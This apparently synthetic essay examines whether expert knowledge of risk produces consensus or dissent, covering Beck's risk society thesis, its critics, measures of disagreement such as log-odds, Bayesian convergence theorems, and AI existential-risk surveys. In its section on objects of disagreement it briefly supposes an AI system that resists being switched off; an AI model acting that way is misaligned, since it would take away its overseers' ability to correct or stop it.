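# Expert Knowledge of Risk: Whether It Brings Agreement or Dissent, and What That Means for Governing AI

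## What experts can disagree about, and how disagreement is measured

Experts often disagree about how dangerous a new technology is, and governments usually have to make rules for it before the experts agree. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a current example. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, puts the chance at 99% that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a loss just as permanent. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, believes the chance is effectively zero. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) uses this contrast as the starting point for a survey.

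Less famous researchers disagree almost as widely. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how likely progress in AI was to wipe out humanity, or strip it of power in a "similarly permanent and severe" way. The 1,321 answers ran from 0% to 100%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026). The median was 5%. Without the top and bottom 5% of answers, the range was still 0% to 70%.

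Disagreement on this scale raises two questions. The first is whether experts agree more or less as they learn about a technology's dangers. The German sociologist Ulrich Beck held that they disagree more, while others expect shared evidence to bring them together. The second is how a government should decide while experts still disagree. Both questions are hard to answer without first knowing what the experts disagree about and how to tell whether their views are getting closer.

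Expert dissent, strictly defined, is disagreement on the same question among people with recognised competence who have seen the same evidence. Experts converge when the spread between their estimates narrows over time. Respondents to the 2023 survey each answered from whatever they happened to have read, so their disagreement does not meet the strict definition of dissent.

### Risk, uncertainty and non-knowledge

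In ordinary speech, "risk" covers any danger. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight limited the word to cases where people can measure the chances, and used "uncertainty" for cases where they cannot. In *Keep it complex*, Andy Stirling (2010) complains that scientific advisers keep ignoring this distinction by treating every gap in knowledge as a measurable risk. He also describes a deeper state, in which nobody has thought of the outcome.

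The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a 2001 review of hazards that regulators recognised late, gives dated examples of all three states. Under **risk**, experts know both the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The agency classes asbestos as a risk from 1965 onwards, because by then doctors knew which lung diseases and cancers the dust caused and how likely they were. Under **uncertainty**, experts know the possible outcomes but not their probabilities. The agency's example is antibiotics in animal feed from 1969 onwards, when scientists knew that the practice might make the drugs less effective in people but not how probable this was.

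Under **non-knowledge**, the outcomes themselves are unknown. An example is chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) before 1974. Chemists first made these industrial chemicals at the end of the 1920s, and their selling point was their great stability. *Why Science Does Not Know* (Wehling, 2021) recounts that some risk assessment preceded mass production in the 1930s. But scientists in the relevant fields never considered that CFCs might rise to the stratosphere, break down there and release chlorine that destroys the ozone layer in a chain reaction. Experts in 1935 therefore could not have disagreed about the probability of ozone loss.

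A danger can move from one state of knowledge to another. The European Environment Agency classifies mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, as a case of ignorance before 1959 and a case of risk from 1965.

The agency calls non-knowledge "ignorance", but usage varies. Georg Simmel brought the term "non-knowledge" into sociology, and Beck took it up only late in his career, according to *Risk as zombie category*, a critique of Beck's work. *Scientific Cultures of Non-Knowledge in the Controversy over Genetically Modified Organisms (GMO)* (Böschen, Kastenhofer and colleagues, 2006) applies the term more broadly, to any absence of knowledge, and sorts cases along three scales: whether people recognise the gap, whether they chose to leave it open, and whether research could close it. The CFC gap was unrecognised and unintended, and research eventually closed it.

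Published estimates of AI catastrophe belong mostly under uncertainty. Experts can name the outcome, but they have no series of past cases from which to calculate a frequency, so a figure of 5% is a judgement. Harms from AI that nobody has yet imagined would fall under non-knowledge, and researchers cannot ask about them by name in a survey.

### Four objects of disagreement

Two experts who contradict each other may disagree about facts and causes, such as whether a chemical damages the liver or whether an AI system trained in a certain way would resist being switched off. They may agree on how a harm could happen but disagree about how likely it is. They may accept the same probability but differ over values, meaning how much harm is acceptable, and to whom. Or they may be answering different questions without noticing, which is a difference of framing.

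Experts can agree on the facts and still disagree about what to do. In *Why do experts disagree?*, Deroover, Knight and colleagues (2022) imagine one source claiming that wine is good for the heart and another claiming that it increases the risk of cancer. Both claims can be true. Two doctors could accept both, and even agree on the size of each effect, yet give a patient opposite advice because one of them gives more weight to avoiding cancer. Deroover and colleagues call this sort of conflict decisional, not informational. More research on wine would not settle it, because the doctors already agree on wine's effects.

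Judging whether evidence is "sufficient" also involves values, though this is easy to miss. The European Environment Agency notes that the standard of proof for acting against a hazard can range from "reasonable grounds for concern" to the criminal court's "beyond reasonable doubt". Where to set it depends on the consequences of being wrong in either direction, and the agency calls the choice "a key political decision with profound ethical implications". Two toxicologists may therefore agree about every experiment but disagree about whether the case against a substance is proven, only because they differ about who should bear the consequences of a mistake.

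Disagreements over framing are even harder to see. Stirling calls such disputes "ambiguity" and lists questions that regulators tend to treat as one, including "is this safe?", "what is safest?" and "is this worse than what we have now?" An expert can honestly call a pesticide safe and still name a different product as the safest.

Scientists' training inclines them towards one framing or another. Böschen and colleagues interviewed German scientists working on genetically modified crops and found that molecular biologists judged the risks mainly by comparison with modern plant breeding, and worked hard to control their experimental conditions. One said that he or she usually cannot interpret results from a system with too many uncontrolled variables. Böschen and colleagues class ecology, by contrast, as a discipline oriented towards uncertainty. When a molecular biologist and an ecologist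 dispute the safety of a crop, they disagree partly about whether a result from a controlled setting answers the question at all.

The AI estimates have the same problem. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures from well-known experts, from 10–20% for Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize in physics, to 99.9% for Yampolskiy, and warns against simply comparing them. Many of the experts give no timeframe, and "doom" may mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or existential catastrophe more generally. The list gives 10–25% for Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. In an interview quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he gave that range for something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", including through people or states misusing AI and conflicts that it might provoke. That covers much more than extinction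 through loss of control. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* also gives Hinton's estimate as 50%, rather than 10–20%.

Why experts disagree is a separate question from what they disagree about. Deroover and colleagues sort the causes into ten types, including differences in competence, in financial interest and in the kind of evidence each expert relies on. They report that laypeople tend to use a narrow set of explanations. A gap between two estimates does not by itself show that either expert is incompetent or has a stake in the answer.

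### Three senses of consensus

"Consensus" is ambiguous in a similar way. It can mean that experts give similar estimates, endorse the same conclusion, or agree on what to do. People shift from one sense to another, although any one can hold without the others.

Estimates can fall within a narrow range because they share a source. Kauk put the 2023 survey question to 241 large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The standard deviation, a common measure of scatter, was 4.6 percentage points, against 23.0 for the human researchers. Kauk does not treat the answers as 241 independent judgements. The models have probably absorbed the same published polls, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar authorities. The same can happen with people, for example when ten specialists all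 take their figure from one report.

Experts can share a conclusion even when their estimates differ widely. One who puts the probability of a danger at 2% and another who puts it at 60% can both sign a statement that the danger deserves attention. Stirling describes committees on toxic substances that spent hours negotiating a single interpretation from divergent views. He thinks it would often have been more accurate to record the differences and the reasons for them. He also cites 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of energy technologies. Many gave tiny uncertainty ranges or none, but their results differed by many orders of magnitude, so someone who read only one study would not have known that experts disagreed.

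Agreement on what to do is the kind that matters most to a government, and people can reach it for different reasons. Dryzek and Niemeyer (2006), in *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals*, separate agreement on values, agreement on beliefs about what a policy will cause, and agreement on the policy itself. They quote the philosopher Jeremy Waldron's example that Christians, followers of Kant and followers of John Stuart Mill can all support religious toleration, each group on different grounds. Conversely, two engineers who both put the chance of a dam failure at 1 in 1,000 a year have no spread between their estimates, but one may want the dam closed while the other would leave it open. Dryzek and Niemeyer add that people who remain divided can still accept their opponents' values as legitimate and their beliefs as credible, which the paper calls meta-consensus.

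### Measuring the spread

Suppose five experts put the probability of some catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 60%. The **median**, or middle value, is 5%. The mean is higher, at 17.2%, because the expert at 60% pulls it up. These figures are invented, but they are spread roughly like the answers in the 2023 survey, which had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

Neither of these shows how spread out the estimates are. The simplest measure of spread is the **gap in percentage points** between the lowest and highest estimates, here 59.9 points. It depends entirely on the two most extreme estimates. The **interquartile range** is the width of the middle half of the answers. With five estimates, it usually runs from the second to the fourth, here from 1% to 20%, or 19 points. If the most worried expert went from 60% to 99%, the gap would grow to 98.9 points and the interquartile range would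 not change.

Percentage points also treat the step from 0.1% to 1% as smaller than the step from 20% to 22%, although the former is a tenfold increase. The **gap in log-odds** corrects for this. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number:

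log-odds = ln( p / (1 − p) )

The natural log of the odds is 0.4 for the expert at 60% and −6.9 for the expert at 0.1%. The gap is 7.3, so the higher odds are about 1,500 times the lower.

Whether experts appear to have converged can depend on which of these measures is used. For example, all five might read the same reassuring study and each cut their odds to a quarter of what they were. If the study were alarming instead, each might multiply their odds by four.

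| | At the start | After the reassuring study | After the alarming study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five estimates | 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20%, 60% | 0.03%, 0.3%, 1.3%, 5.9%, 27.3% | 0.4%, 3.9%, 17.4%, 50%, 85.7% |
| Median | 5% | 1.3% | 17.4% |
| Interquartile range | 19 points | 5.6 points | 46.1 points |
| Lowest to highest, in percentage points | 59.9 | 27.2 | 85.3 |
| Lowest to highest, in log-odds | 7.3 | 7.3 | 7.3 |

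Measured in percentage points, the experts' estimates moved closer together after the good news and further apart after the bad. In log-odds, the distance between them stayed the same, which better reflects the fact that all five read the study in the same way. This matters for any test of Beck's claim, because when experts are becoming more worried from a low starting point, their estimates can spread out in percentage points even if they agree completely about what the new evidence means.

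Percentage points are sometimes the better scale. A planner who multiplies a probability by the size of a loss needs them, and on that scale the gap between 20% and 60% is far larger than the gap between 0.1% and 1%. Log-odds are more useful when the estimates are low. Kauk notes that superforecasters (people selected for an unusually accurate record in forecasting tournaments) and domain experts differ by roughly a factor of ten on existential risk. A tenfold difference between, say, 0.5% and 5% is only 4.5 percentage points. However, log-odds are infinite at 0% and 100%, and the 2023 survey contains both answers. An analyst has to replace those answers with less extreme ones or leave them out, and either choice affects the result.

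Measures of spread also can't make answers from different groups comparable. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) covers an audience at Harvard University whose median answer before the event was in the 40% to 60% band. The question came from the 2023 survey, but with an added condition that AI development goes on "unimpeded", and the audience chose among bands, whereas the researchers had written in a number. The audience members had also chosen to attend, and they answered more than two years after the survey. The difference between 5% in the survey and about 50% at the event therefore doesn't show a change of mind, because different people were answering different questions.

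## The case that more knowledge produces more dissent

The best-known argument that knowledge of risk divides experts comes from Ulrich Beck's *Risk Society*, published in German in 1986 and in English in 1992. Beck observes that rich countries have largely overcome hunger and now have to deal with the side effects of the industry that overcame it, such as pesticides in food and radioactive waste. He calls this stage reflexive modernization. People still argue about who gets how much wealth, but they also argue about who has to live with which hazards, and in those arguments they depend on scientists. Beck expected the scientists to disagree more as they learned more. He gives several reasons, some stronger than others.

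### Hazards that only experts can find

Older dangers were easy to notice. In *On the Logic of Wealth Distribution and Risk Distribution*, the opening chapter of the book, Beck repeats a report that sailors who fell into the Thames in the early nineteenth century died from breathing its fumes, not from drowning. But nobody can smell radiation or taste a trace of pesticide in breast milk. People find out about such hazards through theories, experiments and measuring instruments, which Beck calls the "sensory organs" of science, so they need an expert even to learn that they have been in danger. Beck's example is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where the people at risk had to rely entirely on specialists who made mistakes and contradicted one another.

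A measurement alone does not establish a risk. If doctors find lead in a group of children, someone still has to claim that it came from a particular source and that it will harm them. Beck imagines a woman in suburban Munich nursing her baby son. The pesticide in her milk connects her to the chemical industry and to farmers who specialised and over-fertilised because European farm rules pushed them to. Such chains can be very long, and researchers had even found DDT, an insecticide, in Antarctic penguins. The philosopher David Hume pointed out that nobody observes causation directly, and Beck concludes that claims about the cause of a modern hazard always stay more or less tentative. Two scientists can therefore trace the same hazard to different causes without either breaking a rule of method.

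He illustrates this with the dying forests that alarmed West Germans in the 1980s. People first blamed bark beetles, squirrels or the local forestry office. Once they accepted that industry was responsible, there were many more possible causes: sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides, the products of their breakdown in sunlight, hydrocarbons, or something still unknown. Depending on the cause, the blame would fall on car drivers, coal-fired power stations or factories across the border.

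Beck also holds that every statement about risk contains a value judgement, because someone must decide how much harm is acceptable before anyone can call an exposure safe. He quotes a 1985 report by West Germany's Council of Experts on Environmental Issues, which stated that the population's exposure to lead was not dangerous "on average". Beck replies that if two men have two apples and one eats both, they have eaten one each on average. In its next sentence, the council said that children living near industrial sources sometimes had dangerous concentrations of lead. Both statements can be true, but an expert who puts the average first has made a choice about whose exposure matters.

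The same happens when toxicologists test substances one at a time. Each residue may be insignificant, but people breathe, drink and eat all of them together. Clearing each product separately does not tell the mother in Munich how the combination affects her son.

Interested parties then have good reason to hire their own experts. A company whose product is named as the cause can lose customers and face new regulation, so it pays scientists to dispute the finding and suggest other causes. Beck calls this "counter-science" and says it was becoming a permanent part of industry. Industry's critics also need scientists, because they cannot challenge an invisible hazard without measurements. Beck recounts that people used to dismiss conservationists, who campaigned for a particular wood or species, as enemies of progress. That changed in the United States when biologists described industry's damage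 to whole ecosystems in language the public could follow. Protest groups took up the biologists' arguments, so both sides now had scientists to support them.

Beck concludes that scientists lose their monopoly on defining risk. He puts it bluntly: "There is no expert on risk."

### Why Beck blames the success of science

In the book's chapter on science, Beck goes beyond describing lobbying and argues that scientists have lost authority because science works so well.

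He describes an earlier arrangement in which scientists doubted one another's results within their disciplines but presented them to outsiders as settled. Clients paid for knowledge and did not want to hear the scientists' doubts. When something went wrong, scientists could treat the error as a reason for more research, and their discipline kept its authority.

This arrangement breaks down when one discipline starts to study damage that another helped cause. A chemist develops a pesticide, and years later an ecologist studies what it has done to birds. The chemist now faces a critic with the same tools and standing, who is much harder to dismiss than a layperson and may be competing for the same research money. Historians, sociologists and philosophers meanwhile turned their scepticism on science. Karl Popper had proposed that scientists can refute theories but never finally prove them, and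 his successors found faults even in that principle. Beck thinks the public eventually learned that scientific results are provisional, as scientists had always known.

Specialisation adds to dissent. As research fields divide, they produce findings that may not contradict each other but do not fit together either, so people who use them must decide which ones count. Beck compares the sciences to "self-service shops for financially well endowed customers in need of arguments". A government can settle a policy in advance by choosing which experts to invite. Its opponents, having watched scientists argue, know how to attack an unwelcome study on its methods, and further research gives both sides more findings to choose from.

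This is a plausible account of how people use research, but Beck offers little evidence that scientists' own opinions have moved apart. He is joking when he says that fifteen opinions clash whenever three scientists meet. He says in the preface that the book does not follow "the lines of empirical social research" and has no methodological safeguards. Most of his examples are environmental disputes that were still active in West Germany as he wrote, and he was less likely to notice questions that scientists had already settled.

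### Non-knowledge and disputes over values

Beck later put more weight on what scientists do not know. In *World at Risk*, a 2008 lecture in Seoul, he said that the consequences of global risks are in principle incalculable, because these risks rest on "scientifically generated non-knowing and normative dissent".

Normative dissent is disagreement about values. Beck lists questions that somebody has to answer before anyone can call a product dangerous, including who decides, what counts as proof, who has a right to which information and who compensates the victims. He calls the rules and institutions that determine the answers "relations of definition", by analogy with Marx's relations of production. Experts who answer these questions differently can reach opposite conclusions from the same data.

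Science can generate non-knowledge in two ways. Engineers may introduce a technology whose effects nobody has studied, or researchers may discover a gap in knowledge that nobody had noticed. Beck (2006) uses the example of CFCs and the ozone layer. *The politics of non-knowing* adds environmental chemicals, genetically modified organisms, swine flu and the financial crisis as cases in which people had to act without knowing what might follow.

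The case of CFCs only partly supports Beck's argument. The first warning about ozone, in 1974, made dissent possible for the first time, as must happen whenever a danger moves from non-knowledge to uncertainty. But this doesn't mean that later studies will push experts further apart.

Beck has a better argument for cases where a catastrophe has never happened. He says that decision makers then have to supplement experience and science with imagination, suspicion, fiction and fear. Experts who share a data set may not share any of these, and more data of the same kind may do little to make them agree.

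### Why Beck and Lau reject waiting for better methods

An obvious reply is that scientists disagree for a while and then find out who was right. Beck and his fellow sociologist Christoph Lau (2005), in *Theorie und Empirie reflexiver Modernisierung* ("Theory and Empirical Study of Reflexive Modernization"), treat this reply as a habit of an earlier period, the First Modernity. This is their name for the industrial order of nation states, stable jobs and unquestioned science that reached its height in the 1960s.

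Beck and Lau argue that in the First Modernity, institutions dealt with expert disputes by postponing the answer. If scientists could not agree whether people or nature had caused some environmental damage, everyone assumed that better methods and instruments would eventually settle the matter. In the meantime, institutions could tolerate contradictory answers. Doctors could treat patients without a full scientific basis because they expected research to supply one. Beck and Lau trace this confidence to Henri de Saint-Simon and Auguste Comte, French thinkers of the early nineteenth century who believed that the growth of scientific knowledge drives history. They also quote a motto from safety research, that anything can be made safe given time and money. They say the motto still has influence, although only a minority now believes it.

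Beck and Lau reject the postponement for three reasons. Some disputes are about values, which no instrument can measure. Others concern systems so complex that nobody can isolate a single cause. Scientific and technical development also adds to uncertainty, because scientists produce more non-knowledge along with more knowledge. Institutions can respond by insisting on the old clear categories or by working out more flexible arrangements.

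The point about values is sound, since more research would not reconcile the two doctors who give opposite advice about wine. Complexity is a weaker reason, because researchers may later find ways to isolate a cause that nobody can isolate today, and the older view was only that this could happen. The growth of non-knowledge means scientists may face more open questions in total, but they could still settle any particular one. One of Beck and Lau's examples of a boundary that had become unclear was whether climate change is man-made, which is a factual question that researchers can investigate.

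Beck and Lau also concede that the First Modernity was never as orderly as it looked. Ambiguous cases and deviations from the norm were common, but institutions treated them as faults to be corrected. In Beck and Lau's revised view, the Second Modernity is distinct because its institutions acknowledge ambiguity and plurality. If this is also true of expert disputes, people may now see more dissent even though experts disagree no more than before.

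### Explanations that need no new epoch

David Collingridge and Colin Reeve (1986), in *Science Speaks to Power*, explain the same disputes by their political stakes rather than by historical period. Most scientific claims meet only mild criticism, because a mistake does little damage outside the field. If a botanist misclassifies a moss, a few colleagues waste some time. But if a government may ban a product because of a study, the manufacturer has both the motive and the money to examine every assumption in it. Every study has weak points, so the critics find some. The other side commissions more research, which is then criticised in the same way. Collingridge and Reeve add that where everyone already agrees on a policy, evidence in its favour gets too little criticism.

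On this account, the amount of dissent depends on how much people stand to lose, and knowledge matters only because it gives them something to attack. Experts might stop arguing after a political settlement, even without new evidence. They might also appear united on a poorly studied question because nobody has had a reason to look closely.

Daniel Sarewitz (2004) argues in *How Science Makes Environmental Controversies Worse* that science produces an "excess of objectivity". Nature is complicated enough for different disciplines to produce valid facts that support different sides. In a hypothetical dispute over a dam, an engineer correctly finds that it will prevent floods, a fisheries biologist that it will block salmon, and a climate scientist that its electricity will replace coal. People who already favour the dam will quote the engineer and the climate scientist, and its opponents will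 quote the biologist. A further study by a soil scientist would give one side or the other another true fact to quote.

Nobody in Sarewitz's account is corrupt or mistaken, which distinguishes it from Beck's account of hired counter-experts. Sarewitz adds that scientists may be drawn to disciplines that suit their values, or come to share the outlook of their discipline. The German molecular biologists and ecologists who judged genetically modified crops so differently fit this description. More research will not bring such experts to agree if each group keeps studying its own part of the problem. But they disagree largely about which facts matter, and they can do so without disputing any of the facts.

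Sheila Jasanoff (1996), in *The Dilemma of Environmental Democracy*, argues that science and public participation together often produce "irreducible discord and confusion", even though people expect the opposite of each. She observes that they expect scientists who start from the same questions to reach similar answers in time, and expect decisions to improve as more people take part.

Her main example is how the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) assesses chemicals that may cause cancer. The agency began in the 1970s with about seven principles, most of which could be stated without mathematics, such as counting benign and malignant tumours in test animals equally. Industry and environmental groups both pressed the agency to justify its judgements in more detail. It added more principles, then probabilities for particular groups of people under particular conditions. Each refinement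 answered somebody's objection, but the result was harder to follow and won less support. In the mid-1990s the EPA spent nearly three years on a new 2,000-page assessment of dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product on which it had first reported ten years earlier. A journal responded with a cover picture of a man holding a report entitled "Dioxin Risk: Are We Sure Yet?"

In the dioxin case, the public lost confidence as the analysis grew. The case does not show that toxicologists disagreed more about dioxin in 1995 than in 1985, and Jasanoff does not claim that they did. Her account of a power project at Storm King Mountain in New York bears more directly on expert opinion. Scientists working for the Atomic Energy Commission and for the utility Consolidated Edison built rival models of how the plant's use of cooling water would affect striped bass in the Hudson River. Both groups refined their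 assumptions over a long dispute but still disagreed, and each thought the other's model reflected its employer's interests.

The dispute ended when the parties stopped trying to predict long-term effects on the fish population and concentrated on reducing short-term harm, which they could observe. Experts on opposite sides of the expensive conflict compiled a common set of data on the numbers and distribution of fish, and then reached roughly similar conclusions. They agreed partly because they had given up the harder question for one that their data could answer, so the case gives no reason to think that they would ever have agreed about the long term.

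Westway, a $4 billion plan for a highway and waterfront development in Manhattan, ended differently. The agencies behind the project relied on a report that called the site "biologically impoverished". Three federal agencies responsible for wildlife, fisheries and the environment repeatedly criticised the report between 1977 and 1981. A court and a congressional committee then found serious faults in how the project's supporters had sampled the river and reviewed their own work. The supporters lost credibility, and the opponents won without having to prove that the project would harm the fish. Jasanoff concludes that scientific evidence can settle a dispute only where people also trust the institutions that produce it.

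### Are the hazards real or constructed?

The sociologist Klaus Rasborg has accused Beck of wavering between two ideas of risk. Realists hold that a hazard exists whether or not anyone has noticed it, while constructivists hold that a risk comes into being when people define something as one. *Anxieties of the Modern World* names Rasborg among several critics who make this complaint. Another is William Leiss, who objected in 1992 that readers of Beck can never be quite sure which idea he means.

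Much in Beck's text supports the charge. His opening chapter says that risks at first exist only in people's knowledge of them, so people can magnify or minimise them. A few pages later he calls the early explanations of forest death a "misdiagnosis", which makes sense only if the trees were dying of something in particular. He also says that risks are "both real and unreal".

If a risk is whatever people define it to be, more studies only add more definitions and give experts no reason to agree. But if the forest is dying of a real cause, evidence about that cause should gradually narrow the explanations a competent scientist can defend. Beck appears to need constructivism to explain why experts never stop disagreeing, and realism to explain why the hazards are worth worrying about.

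*From industrial modernity to risk modernity* (Rasborg, 2001) makes the related criticism that Beck used "risk" and "danger" indiscriminately. In the distinction Rasborg uses, the consequences of an action are a risk for the person who decides on it and a danger for the people it affects. A factory owner may therefore see a chimney as a risk while a neighbour sees it as a danger, even if they agree on every measurement. In the Seoul lecture, Beck drew a different distinction, in which nature causes dangers and human decisions create risks, but he then blurred it by calling the new hazards "manufactured uncertainties and dangers".

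Other critics have found Beck too much of a realist. Kawabata lists several of these critics in *リスク認識論における実在主義とは何か* ("What is realism in the theory of risk knowledge?") and asks why Beck never gave up realism. Kawabata points out that a risk concerns future damage, which nobody can know completely, so any account of a risk must be partly a construction.

The best reply to Rasborg builds on this point by treating damage as real and a risk as a claim about future damage, which people construct from measurements, assumptions about causes, and values. Beck gives the example of the nitrates that West German farmers spread on their fields. In 1985 the Council of Experts reported that these chemicals had hardly reached the deep groundwater used for drinking water, because the subsoil was breaking most of them down. Nobody knew how this worked or how long it would continue. The nitrates in the soil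 and the protective effect were real, but the pollution of drinking water was a forecast that depended on what an expert assumed about the subsoil. This reading fits Beck's statement in the Seoul lecture that risks exist by "becoming real".

This makes his position consistent, but it limits what he can claim about dissent. Scientists can keep sampling the groundwater and will eventually learn whose assumptions about the subsoil were better. Evidence can therefore bring experts together on the factual part of a dispute, if it arrives in time. Beck's argument is strongest for disputes about values and framing, and for catastrophes that nobody can safely wait to observe.

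### What would refute the argument

Beck and Lau say they deliberately expose their research programme to the risk of empirical failure. *Questioning World Risk Society* calls for empirical tests of Beck's claims more than two decades after his book appeared. To test the claim about dissent, a researcher must first decide whether it concerns what experts believe or how other people use experts.

Most of Beck's reasons concern how people use expert knowledge. Suppose that 100 toxicologists study a solvent, and 80 think it harmless while 20 do not. After ten years of research, the split is 97 to 3. If the manufacturer and a residents' group each bring one toxicologist to a public hearing before the research and to another after it, the audience sees one expert against another both times. The public dispute looks the same although the experts have converged, and with more money and media attention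 it could look worse. Beck says that a claim about risk can have its social effects whether or not it is scientifically valid. If that is right, we can infer little about how far scientists disagree from how heated a public dispute is.

Some of his reasons do apply to the experts themselves, especially the tentative nature of causal claims and the separation of disciplines. But specialists who study different things are often answering different questions, which is not expert dissent in the strict sense. Scott Lash and Brian Wynne give an example in their introduction to *Risk Society*. British farm workers complained that herbicides were making them ill. A government committee of mostly toxicologists read the laboratory studies and found no risk. The workers returned with more medical cases, which the committee dismissed as anecdotes. After further protests, the committee repeated its conclusion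 but added that the herbicide had to be manufactured and used correctly. The workers knew that this often did not happen. Instructions went missing, protective clothing was inadequate, and people sprayed in the wrong weather to get the job done.

The toxicologists in this case disagreed with the workers, not with one another, about whether to judge the herbicide as used in a laboratory or on a farm. More toxicology would not have resolved this conflict, but a survey of how farm workers actually sprayed might have.

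It therefore helps to separate three meanings of "more knowledge produces more dissent". One is that well-studied hazards attract more public disputes with experts on both sides. This is plausible, and Beck's account of counter-experts explains it well. Another is that research raises more questions than it settles. Beck's example of dying forests fits this, because people stopped blaming beetles and began to argue about sulphur, nitrogen and cars. But opinion had moved closer together on the original question of whether industry was responsible.

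The last claim is the literal one, that experts' answers to a fixed question spread out as evidence accumulates. Researchers could test it by choosing a range of hazards where a lot of money or many lives are at stake, and asking the same experts the same precisely worded question about each hazard every few years. They would need to measure the spread in log-odds as well as percentage points. If the spread narrowed on most of the hazards, the claim would be false. If it widened, Beck would have some support, but they would still need to rule out the other explanations.

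| Account | Why experts disagree | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Beck | Research reveals more side effects, more possible causes and more gaps in knowledge | Estimates on a fixed question draw together as research accumulates |
| Collingridge and Reeve | Those who stand to lose from a decision attack the evidence for it | Experts are just as divided on questions with no bearing on policy |
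| Sarewitz | Disciplines supply different valid facts, which suit different values | Experts within one discipline are as divided as experts from several |
| Jasanoff | More participants demand more analysis, without trusting those who carry it out | Disputes open to many participants end as easily as closed ones, even where trust is low |

A narrowing spread of estimates would not be conclusive if it only reflected pressure to agree. Beck could fairly reply that scientists have often appeared united to outsiders while doubting one another in private. The researchers would therefore have to collect the estimates anonymously. They would also have to track who dropped out, because a panel can appear to converge when its dissenters leave.

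## The case that shared evidence brings experts together

The statistician Harold Jeffreys wrote in 1938 that scientific disagreements tend to disappear as new data accumulate (quoted in Vovk, 2023, *Convergence of opinions*). Beck expected the opposite. Mathematicians can state Jeffreys's view exactly, and they have proved several theorems about when people who start with different opinions will come to agree. The theorems assume ideal reasoners who never miscalculate and always revise their opinions by the same rule.

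### How evidence changes an opinion

The rule is Bayes' theorem, which is simplest in terms of odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose half of all chemicals that harm the liver produce a certain change in rats, but only 5% of harmless ones do. When a toxicologist finds the change, the likelihood ratio is 10. If she had put the odds that her chemical is harmful at 1 to 4 (20%), she should now put them at 10 to 4 (71%).

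Her starting odds come from her own judgement, so critics complain that her later probabilities are subjective too. *Another Approach to Consensus and Maximally Informed Opinions with Increasing Evidence* (Stewart and Nielsen, 2018) describes the usual reply, that people's starting points matter less and less as they take in the same evidence.

For example, one toxicologist puts the probability that a solvent is harmful at 2%, and a colleague puts it at 40%. Three findings then come in, and both toxicologists agree that each has a likelihood ratio of 10.

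| | Doubtful toxicologist | Worried toxicologist | Gap in percentage points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2% | 40% | 38 | 3.5 |
| After one finding | 16.9% | 87.0% | 70 | 3.5 |
| After two findings | 67.1% | 98.5% | 31 | 3.5 |
| After three findings | 95.3% | 99.9% | about 5 | 3.5 |

Both multiply their odds by the same number, so the gap in log-odds never changes. The first tenfold increase raises her estimate by 47 percentage points and his by only 15, because she starts nearer the middle of the scale. After that she is close to 100% and has little room to rise, so his estimate moves closer to hers.

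A survey of the two before and after the first finding would show that research had nearly doubled their disagreement, but two more findings like it would bring them close to agreement. Evidence that eventually brings experts together can therefore increase their disagreement at first.

This stage can last a long time if the evidence is weak. If each finding had a likelihood ratio of 2, the toxicologists would be at 14.0% and 84.2% after three findings, and would need ten findings in total to get about as close as three strong ones brought them. At one study a year, they would move apart for three years and then take another seven to come together.

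The toxicologists can multiply the ratios like this only if the findings are independent. Three papers about the same rats are not independent, and an expert who counts them as three findings will become more confident than an expert who counts them as a single finding.

### Blackwell and Dubins on merging opinions

The two toxicologists agreed in advance about what each finding meant. In 1962 the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a more general result. They considered two people who watch the same endless series of observations, such as daily readings from a pollution monitor. Each starts with a probability for everything the series might contain and updates by Bayes' theorem. If they agree at the start about which events are possible, their forecasts will eventually merge. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture on the theorem, explains that this condition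 means neither person rules out anything the other considers possible. They can still disagree as much as they like about how likely each event is.

To measure how far apart the two forecasters are after t observations, Blackwell and Dubins look for the future event E on which they differ most:

d(t) = largest value, over all E, of | P(E given the first t observations) − Q(E given the first t observations) |

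Here P and Q are the two people's probabilities, and d(t) is the largest difference between them. The theorem is that d(t) shrinks towards zero, so the two people come to agree about every future observation, however complicated the question.

The condition matters because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. The AI researchers who answered 0% or 100% in the 2023 survey were probably rounding, but anyone who meant those answers literally could never change their mind. *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory* (Parmigiani, 2012) therefore limits the theorem to rational people who are "not too opinionated". *Merging and testing opinions* (Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni, 2014) shows that this initial compatibility is essentially necessary for merging. It adds the more technical condition that each person's probabilities must add up correctly over infinite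 lists of separate outcomes. Without it, people with compatible opinions can follow Bayes' theorem and still disagree forever.

Certainty can also prevent agreement in a less obvious way. Suppose one person is sure that a coin lands heads exactly 60% of the time, and another is sure that the figure is 40%. Both accept that any sequence of heads and tails is possible, but each will attribute a surprising one to luck, so no number of tosses will change either forecast.

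QuantEcon simulates two less rigid people watching a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. At the start, a sceptic expects heads on about 11% of tosses and an optimist on about 89%, but neither rules out any value in between. After n tosses, their forecasts for the next toss differ by 7/(n + 9), so the gap falls from 78 percentage points to 24 after 20 tosses, 6 after 100 and about 1 after 600.

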